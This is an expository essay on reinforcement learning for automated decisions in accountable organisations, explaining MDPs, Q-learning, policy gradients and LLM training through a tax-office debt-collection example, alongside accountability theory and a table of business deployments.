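# Reinforcement learning for autonomous decisions in accountable organisations

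## Agents, rewards and accountable organisations: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that grades the result, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that produce the highest total. An accountable organisation, such as a tax authority, a bank or a hospital, is one whose staff make decisions under delegated authority and rules, and whom outsiders can require to explain what they did.

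Organisations have begun to hand decisions to software. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists loans, hiring, insurance prices and parole risk scores among the matters that algorithms already decide or help to decide. A reinforcement learner would go beyond scoring and choose the whole course of action, which it would have learned from a single numerical reward. Assessing whether such a program can meet the standards that an organisation sets for its human decision-makers requires terms from both computer science and public administration.

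### The loop

In *Reinforcement Learning*, still the field's standard reference, Sutton and Barto (2018) define their subject as learning how to match situations with actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody gives the learner the right answers, so it has to try things. An action may change the next situation as well as the next reward, so its full effect may not appear until later. In their view, these two features, trial-and-error search and delayed reward, distinguish reinforcement learning from other approaches.

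A tax office might use a program to decide how to collect overdue debts. Every month, the program reviews each unpaid account and chooses the next step: sending a reminder, offering to spread the payments, or beginning enforcement, which can end with the office seizing wages or property. The program is the *agent*. The *environment* is everything outside the program that responds to its choices, including the debtors, their employers and banks, and the office's own clerks and postal service. The *state* is the summary of an account that the agent uses to make its choice, such as the age of the debt and whether the debtor has been in touch. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, perhaps the money collected that month minus the cost of collecting it. The *policy* is the rule that links each state to an action. It may be partly random, so two identical accounts sometimes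 get different treatment.

Laid out in a line, the process looks like this:

> state → policy picks an action → environment returns a reward and a new state → policy picks the next action → and so on

The steps need not follow the clock. They can be any successive stages at which someone has to decide.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. They always include the calculation of the reward, because the reward defines the task. At the tax office, then, somebody other than the agent decides what counts as success. They also mostly assume that some other system has already prepared the state, the information the agent receives, and they concentrate on what to do with it. If the office's records have no field for a recent bereavement, the agent cannot take one into account.

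An agent that considered only the next reward would often choose badly. It also needs to estimate the total reward it can expect from a given state onward, which Sutton and Barto call the state's *value*. An account on a payment plan may bring in little this month but still have a higher value than one where the office has just seized a car, because the instalments keep coming. The agent receives rewards directly, but it has to estimate values from experience and keep revising them. Most of the methods in the textbook are ways of doing this efficiently.

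An agent that always takes the action that looks best at present may never find out that another works better, so it has to use some of its choices for *exploration*, taking actions in order to learn their effects. In a board game, the agent loses a few matches as a result. At the tax office, exploration could mean offering instalments to people who would have been sent to enforcement on the basis of past results. It could also mean starting enforcement against people who would have paid after a reminder, which would harm them so that the agent could learn.

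Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers call reinforcement learning systems "agents" only because they act autonomously in their environment. The word implies that the human designer is one step removed from the choice, but not that the system is aware of its actions or responsible for them. It can mislead because in law and in ordinary speech an agent is somebody who acts on another's behalf and can take the blame.

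### Where the framework came from

This picture came from two lines of research that were largely separate for decades. One started in animal psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike stated his Law of Effect, which says that in a given situation an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine along these lines in 1948. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie devised MENACE, a version made of matchboxes that played noughts and crosses. It had one box for every position on the board, and each box held coloured beads, with one colour per possible move. To make a move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes that had been used or removed some, depending on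 the result. The beads were the policy, so anyone could check what MENACE had learned by counting those in each box.

The other line came from engineering, where optimal control is the problem of designing a controller that maximises or minimises some measure of a system's behaviour over time. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed a general method for solving it, dynamic programming. He also introduced the formal model that reinforcement learning still uses, the *Markov decision process*, in which the present state holds everything that matters for predicting the next one. The usual methods required a complete description of the system, which a tax office does not have for its debtors.

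Barto and Sutton began working together at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in the late 1970s, Barto as a postdoctoral researcher and Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, as his student. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, had prompted their project. He thought that the study of learning had neglected systems that try to get something from their surroundings. Barto and Sutton turned this into a general problem with its own algorithms, and in 1989 Chris Watkins fully joined it to dynamic programming. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing. ACM (2025) credited them with the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of the field, and stressed that, unlike in the older theory, the agent does not have to know in advance how its environment works or what the rewards will be. The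 later results it listed included AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and the second stage of ChatGPT's training.

### Rules, predictions and bandits

A tax office can automate its collections without machine learning. A programmer could write a rule that sends an account to enforcement if the debtor has ignored every reminder and owns property. Handwritten rules work where people can state what they want done in each case. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast a diagnostic questionnaire, which a programmer can easily turn into code because it is already a flowchart, with a doctor's reading of a CT scan, which nobody can write down in the same way. When people write the rules, they decide beforehand what happens in each case, and others can read those decisions and object to them. In reinforcement learning, people decide what counts as a good result,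 and training produces the rule.

*Supervised learning* helps where people can recognise the right answer but cannot state the rule behind it. Trainers supply labelled examples, such as scans with experts' diagnoses attached, and the program extends the pattern to new cases. Most scoring systems that banks and public bodies use are of this type. In Caetano and colleagues' loan example, a bank feeds in the records of customers who did and did not repay, and gets back a model that estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay. The bank must still decide at what probability, and on what other grounds, it will lend. A similar model at the tax office might predict that a certain debtor will probably not pay next month. The office could use that same prediction to justify either offering instalments or seizing the debtor's property before other creditors do.

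The feedback differs as well. Sutton and Barto call the labels of supervised learning *instructive*, because they name the correct action regardless of what the learner did. Reward is *evaluative*. It grades the action that the agent took and leaves open whether a different one would have done better. If the office seizes somebody's wages and the money comes in, the reward is good, and nobody has learned whether a reminder would have brought in the same sum. (Real systems often mix the two, with a supervised component inside a reinforcement learner.)

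The closest relative of reinforcement learning is the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several levers, each paying out at random around its own unknown average, and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. In a *contextual bandit*, the player also sees a clue before each pull, such as the colour of the machine's display, and can learn which lever suits which colour. This already involves exploration and a policy, but each pull affects only the immediate payout. Sutton and Barto place the contextual bandit between the basic bandit problem and the full reinforcement learning problem, in which an action can affect the next situation as well as the reward.

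A bandit would treat each month's choice as though it had no effect on later months, which matters a good deal in debt collection. It could learn that enforcement yields the most cash within thirty days, but not that a plumber whose van is seized stops earning and then stops paying next year's tax too. Where a choice has no effect on later months, the bandit is the simpler tool and probably the better one.

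### Accountability

A *governed organisation* is a body that makes decisions under delegated authority, within rules, and subject to review. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) describes public-sector delegation as a chain. Voters delegate their authority to representatives, who delegate most of theirs to ministers, who pass much of it to civil servants or separate agencies. Companies have a shorter chain, from the board through management to front-line staff. In both chains, each party is accountable to the one that gave it authority.

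The word "accountability" has roots in tax administration. In 1085, William I of England required property holders in his realm to render a count of what they owned. Authorities now account to citizens instead. The word has also become a vague term of praise for anything open, fair or well run, so Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

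Suppose the tax office seizes a woman's wages while her appeal against the debt is still pending, and she complains to the ombudsman. The office is the actor and the ombudsman the forum. The office must explain what it did and why, and the ombudsman can ask further questions before issuing a finding. In many countries an ombudsman has no power to punish anyone, which is why Bovens writes of consequences and not of sanctions. Parliament may read the finding and press the minister, who may press the head of the office. The possibility of consequences is enough, but without it, Bovens argues, the office would merely be supplying information. The case also has to be investigated before it is judged, since, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* puts it, following the political scientist Johan Olsen, accountability involves establishing the facts and assigning causality.

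One seizure can come before several forums. A court would ask whether it was lawful. A member of parliament might ask why the office pursues plumbers and not property developers, and the audit office would ask whether the seizure was worth the cost. Each applies its own criteria, so an explanation that satisfies one may be useless to another.

Four neighbouring terms need keeping apart from accountability, and each can be present at the tax office without it.

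- *Transparency* is openness to anyone who cares to look. If the office publishes its collection manual on its website, that is transparent, but no particular body has to read the manual and no official has to defend it.
- *Control* means having power over what someone does. The head of the office may forbid all seizures in December, and the collectors will comply without explaining anything to anybody. Bovens counts accountability as one form of control among others, which include orders, regulations and financial incentives.
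- *Responsibility* for a task belongs to whoever has the duty to do it. A collector who checks a file twice because the case is hers is acting responsibly even if no one will ever ask about it.
- *Liability* is the legal exposure to a penalty or a claim. When bailiffs take the wrong man's car, the office may have to compensate him, and it can pay up without any official accounting for the mistake.

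With a learning agent, control is the concept most easily confused with accountability. A reward works as an incentive, steering conduct in advance. A debt-collection agent could therefore do exactly what its reward encouraged, and so be completely under an office's control in that sense, while the office was still unable to explain to the ombudsman why a particular woman lost her wages.

### Five demands

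When people do the work, management sets objectives and detailed rules, and the front line follows the rules and uses its judgement where they don't cover a case. A compliance department checks that the business units do this, as do internal auditors, who report separately to the board. Caetano and colleagues observe that with a learning system, developers turn management's objectives into code, and the machines then generate the detailed rules and carry them out. The board, the auditors and the courts still want the same five things they wanted from the human collectors. The first three follow from delegation and review, and the last two directly from Bovens's definition.

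1. An authorised purpose. Parliament, not the collector, decides what the tax office is for, and whoever collects the debts has to pursue that purpose and no private one. For a reinforcement learner the purpose has to arrive in the form of a reward.
2. Obedience to rules. Some steps are forbidden however much money they would bring in, such as enforcing a debt while the law suspends collection.
3. Evidence of fitness. The office wants grounds for believing that a collector can do the job before it hands over the files, and auditors will want to see later that the belief still holds.
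4. Reasons. The woman whose wages the office seized can ask why it chose that step, in her case and at that moment, and so can the ombudsman. A general account of how the system works would not answer her.
5. Someone who answers. Bovens's actor is an official or an organisation. Software cannot take that place, and Caetano and colleagues note that even the phrase "delegating to an algorithm" is loose talk in legal terms, because an algorithm is not a legal subject and cannot hold anyone's authority. A person or a body has to appear before the forum, including for a choice that no person made.

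## How an agent learns a policy from reward

A two-state version of the tax office's problem still contains most of what an agent has to learn. An unpaid account is either *early* or *late*, and every debt is 100. On an early account, the agent can send a reminder or impose a *levy*, which means seizing funds from the debtor's wages or bank account. On a late account, it can impose a levy or write the debt off. A reminder costs the office 1 and a levy costs 20. The reward is the money collected minus the cost of the action.

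| State | Action | Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Remind | Debtor pays, account closes | 0.5 | 99 |
| Early | Remind | No payment, account turns late | 0.5 | −1 |
| Early | Levy | Levy succeeds, account closes | 0.8 | 80 |
| Early | Levy | Levy fails, account closes | 0.2 | −20 |
| Late | Levy | Levy succeeds, account closes | 0.6 | 80 |
| Late | Levy | Levy fails, account closes | 0.4 | −20 |
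| Late | Write off | Account closes | 1 | 0 |

### States, returns and values

The table defines a complete Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so every late account here has the same 0.6 chance of a successful levy. If debtors who once kept to a payment plan are easier to collect from, the office has to include that history in the state for the model to be correct.

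The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

> G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts for 90 per cent of its size if it comes one step later and 81 per cent if it comes two steps later. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". They introduce discounting because some tasks never end, so their rewards could add up to infinity. A γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Tax accounts do close, so the office could set γ to 1 and the sum would still be finite.

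The *value function* vπ(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows policy π (pi) from then on. The *action-value function* qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Both depend on what the agent will do later, so judging whether to remind a debtor requires knowing what the office does with people who ignore reminders. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent writes off half of all late accounts at random. A late account is then worth 20 on average, which makes an early reminder worth 58 and an early levy 60. If the agent instead levies every late account, the reminder becomes the better choice.

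An *optimal* policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and a finite MDP always has at least one. Its action values, written q*, satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

> q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max q*(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over everything that may happen next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it. A closed account is worth 0, so the example can be solved from the end backwards:

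- Late levy: 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40. Writing off yields 0, so a late account is worth 40.
- Early reminder: 0.5 × 100 − 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 67.
- Early levy: 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60.

The best policy is to remind first and levy only if the account turns late. An agent that has these numbers can choose the action with the highest number in the present state without looking further ahead, because each number already includes the rewards to come. The numbers hold only for this reward and these permitted actions, so a different reward or a limit on levies could change the best policy.

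### What the discount factor decides

With γ at 0, a reminder is worth 49, because the 40 from a later levy no longer counts. A levy is still worth 60, so the agent levies at once. For any γ, a reminder is worth 49 + 20γ, which reaches 60 at γ = 0.55. The agent therefore levies every early account when γ is below 0.55 and sends a reminder when it is above.

A technical setting determines whether the agent reminds or levies first, and therefore how taxpayers are treated. If the agent reminds 100 debtors first, on average 50 pay and the other 50 face a levy, which succeeds against 30. If it levies first, all 100 face a levy, which succeeds against 80. The office collects 8,000 either way, but levying first brings the money in a little sooner, costs the office 900 more, and subjects twice as many people to a levy.

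Engineers often choose a lower discount factor γ because it can make learning faster and more stable, so γ may not match the organisation's financial discount rate. An office that discounts money at 5 per cent a year would need a γ of about 0.996 for monthly steps. With a monthly γ of 0.9, money a year away counts for only 28 per cent of its amount.

The length of a step also affects the policy. Suppose the office keeps γ at 0.9 but the program now reviews accounts every five days, so an account takes six steps to turn late after an unanswered reminder. The value of the later levy is then multiplied by 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and reminding is worth 59.6. The agent now levies first, although the reward and the debtors' behaviour have not changed.

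### Learning from one step at a time

These calculations used the probabilities in the table, but a real tax office has only its accounts and what happened to them. The simplest way to estimate a state's value from this experience is to wait until each account closes, add up the rewards, and average the totals. Methods that do this are called *Monte Carlo* methods.

*Temporal-difference learning* does not wait. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new state:

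> V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The arrow means "replace with". The sum r + γV(s′) is the *target*, and the whole bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the target and the old estimate. The *step size* α (alpha) sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Sutton and Barto compare the agent to a driver who expects a 30-minute journey home. After 25 minutes she is stuck in traffic and thinks she needs another 25. She can revise her estimate from 30 towards 50 before she gets home.

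Revising one estimate using another is called *bootstrapping*. For a fixed policy and a table of states, the method provably converges to the true values, even though the second estimate may also be wrong. In practice it has usually been faster than Monte Carlo on tasks that involve chance, though Sutton and Barto say nobody has proved that it must be.

Sutton and Barto explain the difference between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning with eight short records. Seven begin in state B and end at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. The eighth begins in state A, moves to B without reward, and ends there with 0. Six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1, so both methods give B a value of 0.75. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only record that began there had no reward. Temporal-difference learning, run repeatedly over the same records, gives A a value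 of 0.75, because A led to B and B has a value of 0.75. Sutton and Barto expect 0.75 to predict future cases better, provided that the process is Markov.

Temporal-difference learning values a recently widowed taxpayer's account as though, once overdue, it will be like overdue accounts in general. If the overdue state does not record her bereavement and she is less able to pay than others, the estimate will be too high, and more data of the same sort will not correct it.

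### Q-learning

Values of states alone do not tell an agent which action to take if it lacks the table of probabilities. It needs values of actions, and *Q-learning*, Watkins's method of 1989, estimates them directly. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state and adjusts it after each step:

> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This rule adapts the Bellman optimality equation for learning by using one observed outcome in place of the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose the agent's current estimates are 50 for reminding and 40 for a late levy, and its step size is 0.1. It sends a reminder and the debtor does not pay.

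1. The reward is −1, the cost of the reminder.
2. The account is now late, and the best action there has an estimated value of 40. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35.
3. The error is 35 − 50 = −15.
4. The agent adds a tenth of the error to its estimate, which falls from 50 to 48.5.

If the debtor had paid, the target would have been 99 and the estimate would have risen to 54.9. Payment and non-payment are equally likely, so the estimate tends to rise while it is below 67. At 67, a payment raises it by 3.2 and a non-payment lowers it by 3.2, so on average it does not change. The agent thus learns the correct value without estimating the probability that a reminder works.

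But the agent will find it only by exploring, because a reminder at 50 looks worse than a levy at 60. A common way to explore is the *ε-greedy* (epsilon-greedy) rule, under which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε.

Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, so the agent can learn about one policy while following another. Its target uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent tries a different one as an experiment. *Sarsa*, an *on-policy* method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Sutton and Barto compare the two on a grid where each step earns a reward of −1 and stepping off a cliff earns −100, with both agents acting at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest route, along the edge, but sometimes fell off because of its random steps. Sarsa learned a longer route away from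 the edge and collected more reward during training. If the experiments gradually stopped, both methods would end up on the shortest route. Q-learning's values are therefore not a reliable forecast of the reward an office will collect while it continues to experiment.

### When the guarantee holds

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, its estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values under the conditions below. According to *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021), Watkins outlined the first proof in 1989 and gave it more fully with Peter Dayan in 1992. John Tsitsiklis proved convergence for a far more general pattern of updates in 1994, and researchers later worked out how fast the estimates converge.

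The course notes *Q-Learning* set out the conditions. The numbers of states and actions must be finite. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. And the step sizes for each pair of state and action must satisfy

> Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞

The first sum ensures that the agent can correct its starting estimate, however inaccurate. The second makes the steps shrink quickly enough for chance outcomes to stop moving the estimate. A step size of 1 on the first visit, ½ on the second, ⅓ on the third and so on meets both requirements. A constant step size of 0.1 fails the second, so the estimate for reminding would keep fluctuating around 67. Designers often accept this because debtors change, and an agent with very small steps would adapt slowly.

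No office can try an action infinitely often, so the agent may still rank actions wrongly. Suppose it already has the correct value for late accounts and averages its targets. The target for a reminder is either 99 or 35, and the reward for an early levy is either 80 or −20. After a hundred trials of each, the agent would still wrongly rank the levy above the reminder about one time in twelve, though after a thousand trials of each it would very rarely do so. A real account has many more than two states, and each needs its own trials. The guarantee also covers only the reward and state as the office has defined them. If either leaves out something important, Q-learning will converge to the wrong policy just as reliably.

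### When the guarantee lapses

Twenty yes-or-no fields on an account make over a million possible states, most of which the office would never see twice. Large problems therefore need *function approximation*. The agent computes its estimates from a formula with adjustable *weights*, often a neural network, instead of storing a number for each state. What it learns from one account then carries over to similar ones. But an update for one account also shifts the estimates for others, including the estimate that served as the target.

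Sutton and Barto use two states and a single weight w to show how value estimates can grow without limit. The estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The agent repeatedly updates w after a move from the first state to the second, with a reward of 0. If w starts at 10, γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the error is 8 and w rises to 10.8. This also raises the second state's estimate to 21.6, so the next error grows to 8.64. After a hundred updates w is about 22,000, although every reward was 0. The growth occurs for any γ above 0.5, and a smaller step size only slows it.

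An agent learning from its own actions would have to continue from the second state and would discover that the expected reward was not there. Off-policy data may lack that correction because the records come from someone who acted differently at that point. Sutton and Barto conclude that instability is a danger when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training are combined, which they call the *deadly triad*. If only two of the three are present, instability can be avoided. It can occur even without chance or ignorance of the environment. In a well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird, all rewards are zero and the formula can represent the right answer exactly, yet the weights grow without limit even when the updates use the true probabilities.

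A tax office would find it hard to give up any of the three. Without function approximation, the agent cannot handle realistic accounts. Without bootstrapping, it has to wait for accounts to close and usually needs more data. An office that wants to learn from its archive also needs off-policy training, because human collectors made the archived decisions. Replacing Q-learning with Sarsa avoids off-policy training only if the agent learns from its own decisions.

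Still, the triad makes failure possible but not certain. DeepMind's deep Q-network combined all three elements and in 2015 reached roughly the level of a professional games tester across 49 Atari games. DeepMind steadied the training by replaying past experience in random order and holding the targets fixed for a while. Sutton and Barto know of no case in which Q-learning diverged while the agent was following its own ε-greedy policy, but they have no proof that it cannot. The theorem for tables no longer covers the trained agent, so an office asked for evidence of fitness would have to rely on tests of that agent.

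### Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning derives a policy from the action values, whereas *policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with weights θ (theta) that gives each action a probability, and the agent changes the weights to raise the expected return, J(θ).

At first sight this requires knowledge the agent lacks. If it sends more reminders, more accounts will turn late, so a change in the policy also changes the mix of accounts the agent will face. The *policy gradient theorem* gets round this:

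> ∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ qπ(s, a) ∇π(a | s, θ)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, ∝ means "proportional to", and μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s under its present policy. The agent does not need to work out how μ would change with the policy. It can follow its present policy, observe the accounts that come up, and estimate the direction of the gradient from them.

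The simplest method built on the theorem is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After an account closes, the agent makes this update for each action it took:

> θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

The last factor is the change in weights that would most increase the probability of taking the same action again. Multiplying it by the return G makes the change larger after a good result than after a mediocre one, and reverses it after a loss.

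Suppose a single weight governs early accounts, reminders and levies start out equally likely, and the step size is 0.01. If the agent sends a reminder and the debtor pays, the return is 99 and the probability of a reminder rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If the agent instead levies successfully, the return is 80 and the probability of a reminder falls to 40 per cent. A success therefore reinforces whichever action came before it, even the inferior one. The updates favour reminders only on average, because reminders are worth 67 and levies 60 (as long as the agent levies late accounts). This average movement is less than a twenty-fifth of the rise after the single successful reminder, which is why REINFORCE tends to learn slowly.

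Subtracting a *baseline* from the return helps a good deal. The average return from an early account under this half-and-half policy is 63.5. Subtracting this average gives 35.5 for a paid reminder, 16.5 for a successful levy and −83.5 for a failed levy. This makes the updates for ordinary successes much smaller without changing the average direction of all updates.

An *actor–critic* method takes a further step. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function that the agent learns alongside it. Instead of waiting for the full return, the agent multiplies by the temporal-difference error:

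> θ ← θ + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ] ∇ ln π(a | s, θ)

Suppose the critic estimates the value of an early account at 63.5 and a late one at 40. When a reminder goes unanswered, the error is −1 + 36 − 63.5 = −28.5, and the agent can lower the probability of reminders while the account is still open, before anyone has tried a levy. Using the critic's estimates also makes the updates less erratic, but it introduces bias, since a critic that undervalues late accounts will discourage reminders worth sending.

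Sutton and Barto note that policy gradient methods have stronger convergence guarantees than methods based on action values, because a small change in the weights changes the action probabilities only slightly. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, REINFORCE converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would improve, though a much better policy may exist.

These methods can also learn to choose actions at random when that earns more reward. Sutton and Barto describe a short corridor whose three positions look identical to the agent, although the controls for left and right are swapped in the middle one. An agent that nearly always goes right, or nearly always left, needs more than 44 steps on average to get out, while one that goes right with probability 0.59 needs fewer than 12. Similarly, if a tax office's records do not distinguish between different kinds of debtor,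 the best policy it can learn could be one that treats identical-looking accounts differently. That may be good optimisation, but the office would have to tell a taxpayer that she was treated worse than someone with the same file because of chance.

### Online, offline and simulated experience

In *online* learning, the agent acts, observes the result and updates its estimates or its policy as it goes, so it can test its mistaken estimates. If it overrates levies, for example, it will try more of them and observe that they fail. But exploration can harm debtors, and the policy applied to a taxpayer in March may differ from the one applied in February.

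In *offline* learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records and takes no actions until training is over. The tax office could use ten years of files from its human collectors. This avoids harm from experiments during training, but the agent cannot try an action to resolve a doubt about its effects. If the collectors never levied an early account, the table entry for that action stays at whatever number the programmer first entered. If that number is 0, the agent will never levy early accounts, and if it is 100, it always will. The files support neither policy. The problem is harder to spot with a neural network, because the network produces a plausible-looking estimate even for an action nobody has tried. The maximum in Q-learning then tends to select estimates that are too high. Many offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to what the records contain, or lower the estimated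 values of rare actions.

The files may also be misleading about actions that collectors did take. If collectors sent reminders mainly to people who had sounded willing to pay when called, and nobody noted the calls in the files, reminders will look more effective than they are.

A *simulator* is a program that imitates the environment, so that the agent can practise without touching a real account. Q-learning can use simulated or real experience, and *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* explicitly allows samples from either. Simulation suits board games very well, because a program that follows the rules of Go simulates the game perfectly, but no one has equivalent rules for how debtors behave. Suppose the office's simulator gives reminders a 30 per cent chance of success when the true figure is 50 per cent. In the simulator, reminding is worth 54.2 and levying 60, so the agent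 learns to levy everybody, and it would pass every test that the office ran in the same simulator. The best action changes at a success rate of about 39 per cent, so an office that relied on this simulator would need data from real debtors to find out which side of that threshold the true rate was on.

### Language models as agents

Large language models learn from reward in the same way, but only after they have learned to predict text. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, since it gives a probability to every possible token. The reward usually comes when the answer is complete. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) defines the objective as the expected reward over training questions and answers sampled from the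 model, a quantity that developers typically maximise with policy gradient methods.

Two of these methods are especially common. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) limits how far the policy moves in each update and normally uses a critic. Instead of a critic, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) uses the average reward of several answers the model writes to the same question as the baseline. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct answers more probable and the other six less so.

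The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits reinforcement learning with marked gains in how well models follow instructions and reason. The rewards behind these gains come from two main sources. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the older one, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements, and then train the language model to score highly on it. For the tax office, staff might compare two draft letters to a debtor. The language model's reward would then be the reward model's prediction of what staff would prefer, not a judgement from the staff themselves. A variant called *direct preference optimisation* drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the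 comparisons, which turns the task into a form of supervised learning.

The newer source of reward is an automatic check of whether the model reached the right answer or its code passes the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the same objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write out long chains of reasoning from rules that rewarded a correct answer in the correct format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* now calls such training the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents.

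*Agentic Large Language Models* also calls it an improvement on human feedback, but that holds only where a program can check the result. A program can check that a letter gives the right sum and deadline, but it can't check in the same way that seizing a carer's wages was proportionate. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) contrasts "noisy" human preferences with deterministic rewards. A deterministic check is consistent, but a badly written one will reward the same mistake every time.

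An agent built on a language model can take actions as well as write answers. It might look up an account, read the correspondence, calculate the interest and send a letter, with each result added to the text from which it chooses its next step. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) traces the spread of reinforcement learning to such tasks, including software engineering and the operation of graphical interfaces. The problem of delayed reward recurs in long tasks. A single reward for final success gives every step the same credit, as *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) points out. If the agent opens the wrong taxpayer's file, notices, opens the right one and collects the debt, training reinforces the wrong lookup along with the other steps. Some developers therefore reward individual steps, often using another language model to judge them. *Lean4AgenticRL* instead expresses the agent's steps in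 a formal language so that a program can check them.

Developers usually deploy a language model with its weights fixed after training. If the tax office used such a model as an agent, a failed levy would not change the model's weights. The agent could still behave differently the next day, because the text it works from includes the office's instructions and any notes it keeps. Its policy would change more thoroughly when the supplier replaced the model with a new version. In either case, another organisation would have trained the policy, using rewards the office did not write and tasks that mostly had nothing to do with tax.

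## Which decisions organisations have given to reinforcement learning

An organisation rarely hands over a whole decision. Somebody has to define the options, choose one, check the choice and carry it out, and software can take over any of these parts while people or older programs keep the rest. The autonomy of a learning agent depends on which parts it has. At the tax office, the possibilities form a rough scale:

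1. *Advising.* The agent recommends a levy, and a collector decides whether to impose it.
2. *Choosing within a menu.* The office decides that certain accounts may get either a reminder or a payment plan, and the agent picks one for each account.
3. *Acting with a veto.* The agent's levy goes ahead unless a collector, or a second program, blocks it.
4. *Acting alone.* The agent picks the step and carries it out, and nobody can stop it beforehand.

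A system can both restrict the agent to a menu of options and subject its choice to a veto. An agent may advise another program instead of a person, so a low place on the scale does not guarantee that anybody supervises the result.

New York State's tax department has used reinforcement learning for debt collection itself, but most of the documented cases come from technology companies.

### What counts as a deployment

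Papers often call an application "real-world" when the agent has only been run on historical data or in a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) is stricter. It counts a case as a production deployment only if documents show what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how its effect was measured. Few cases meet this standard. One study of share trading used a year and a half of NASDAQ order data, recorded to the millisecond, but its agents never traded in a live market.

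The gains one should expect depend on the type of test. Rawat finds improvements of tens of per cent to more than 100 per cent in simulations and historical tests, but typically about one or two per cent against established live systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025) lists energy savings of up to 22 per cent but does not separate simulated results from live ones, so an organisation cannot use that figure to forecast its own savings.

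These are the main business systems in Rawat's survey, apart from cooling and ride-hailing:

| System | What the learner controls | Place on the scale | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | One of several lists of candidate videos | Advises a ranking program | Watch time up 0.85% on the previous learned version |
| Taobao listings of new products | A score that a ranking program mixes with its own | Advises a ranking program | Sales value of new products up 18% |
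| Meta ad bidding | A couple of dozen settings in an existing bidding rule | Advises engineers, who test the settings before launch | Main performance measure up 0.16–0.17% |
| Facebook notifications | Whether to send or drop each one | Chooses within a menu | Higher user activity, no figure given |
| Alibaba search advertising | One bidding setting an hour, from 100 levels | Chooses within a menu | Purchases per unit of advertising cost up 13% |
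| Tmall prices | The price of each product, within its past range | Chooses within a menu | Revenue per visitor of 0.22 against 0.16 under manual pricing (rescaled) |
| Budget hotels in Shanghai | An average discount of 10, 20 or 30% | Chooses within a menu | Revenue per available room up 11.8% |
| YouTube video compression | One compression setting per frame | Chooses within a menu | Data use down 4% |
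| Tmall stock ordering | Order quantities for over 100,000 products | Close to acting alone | Goods in stock for one to two days less, no more shortages |

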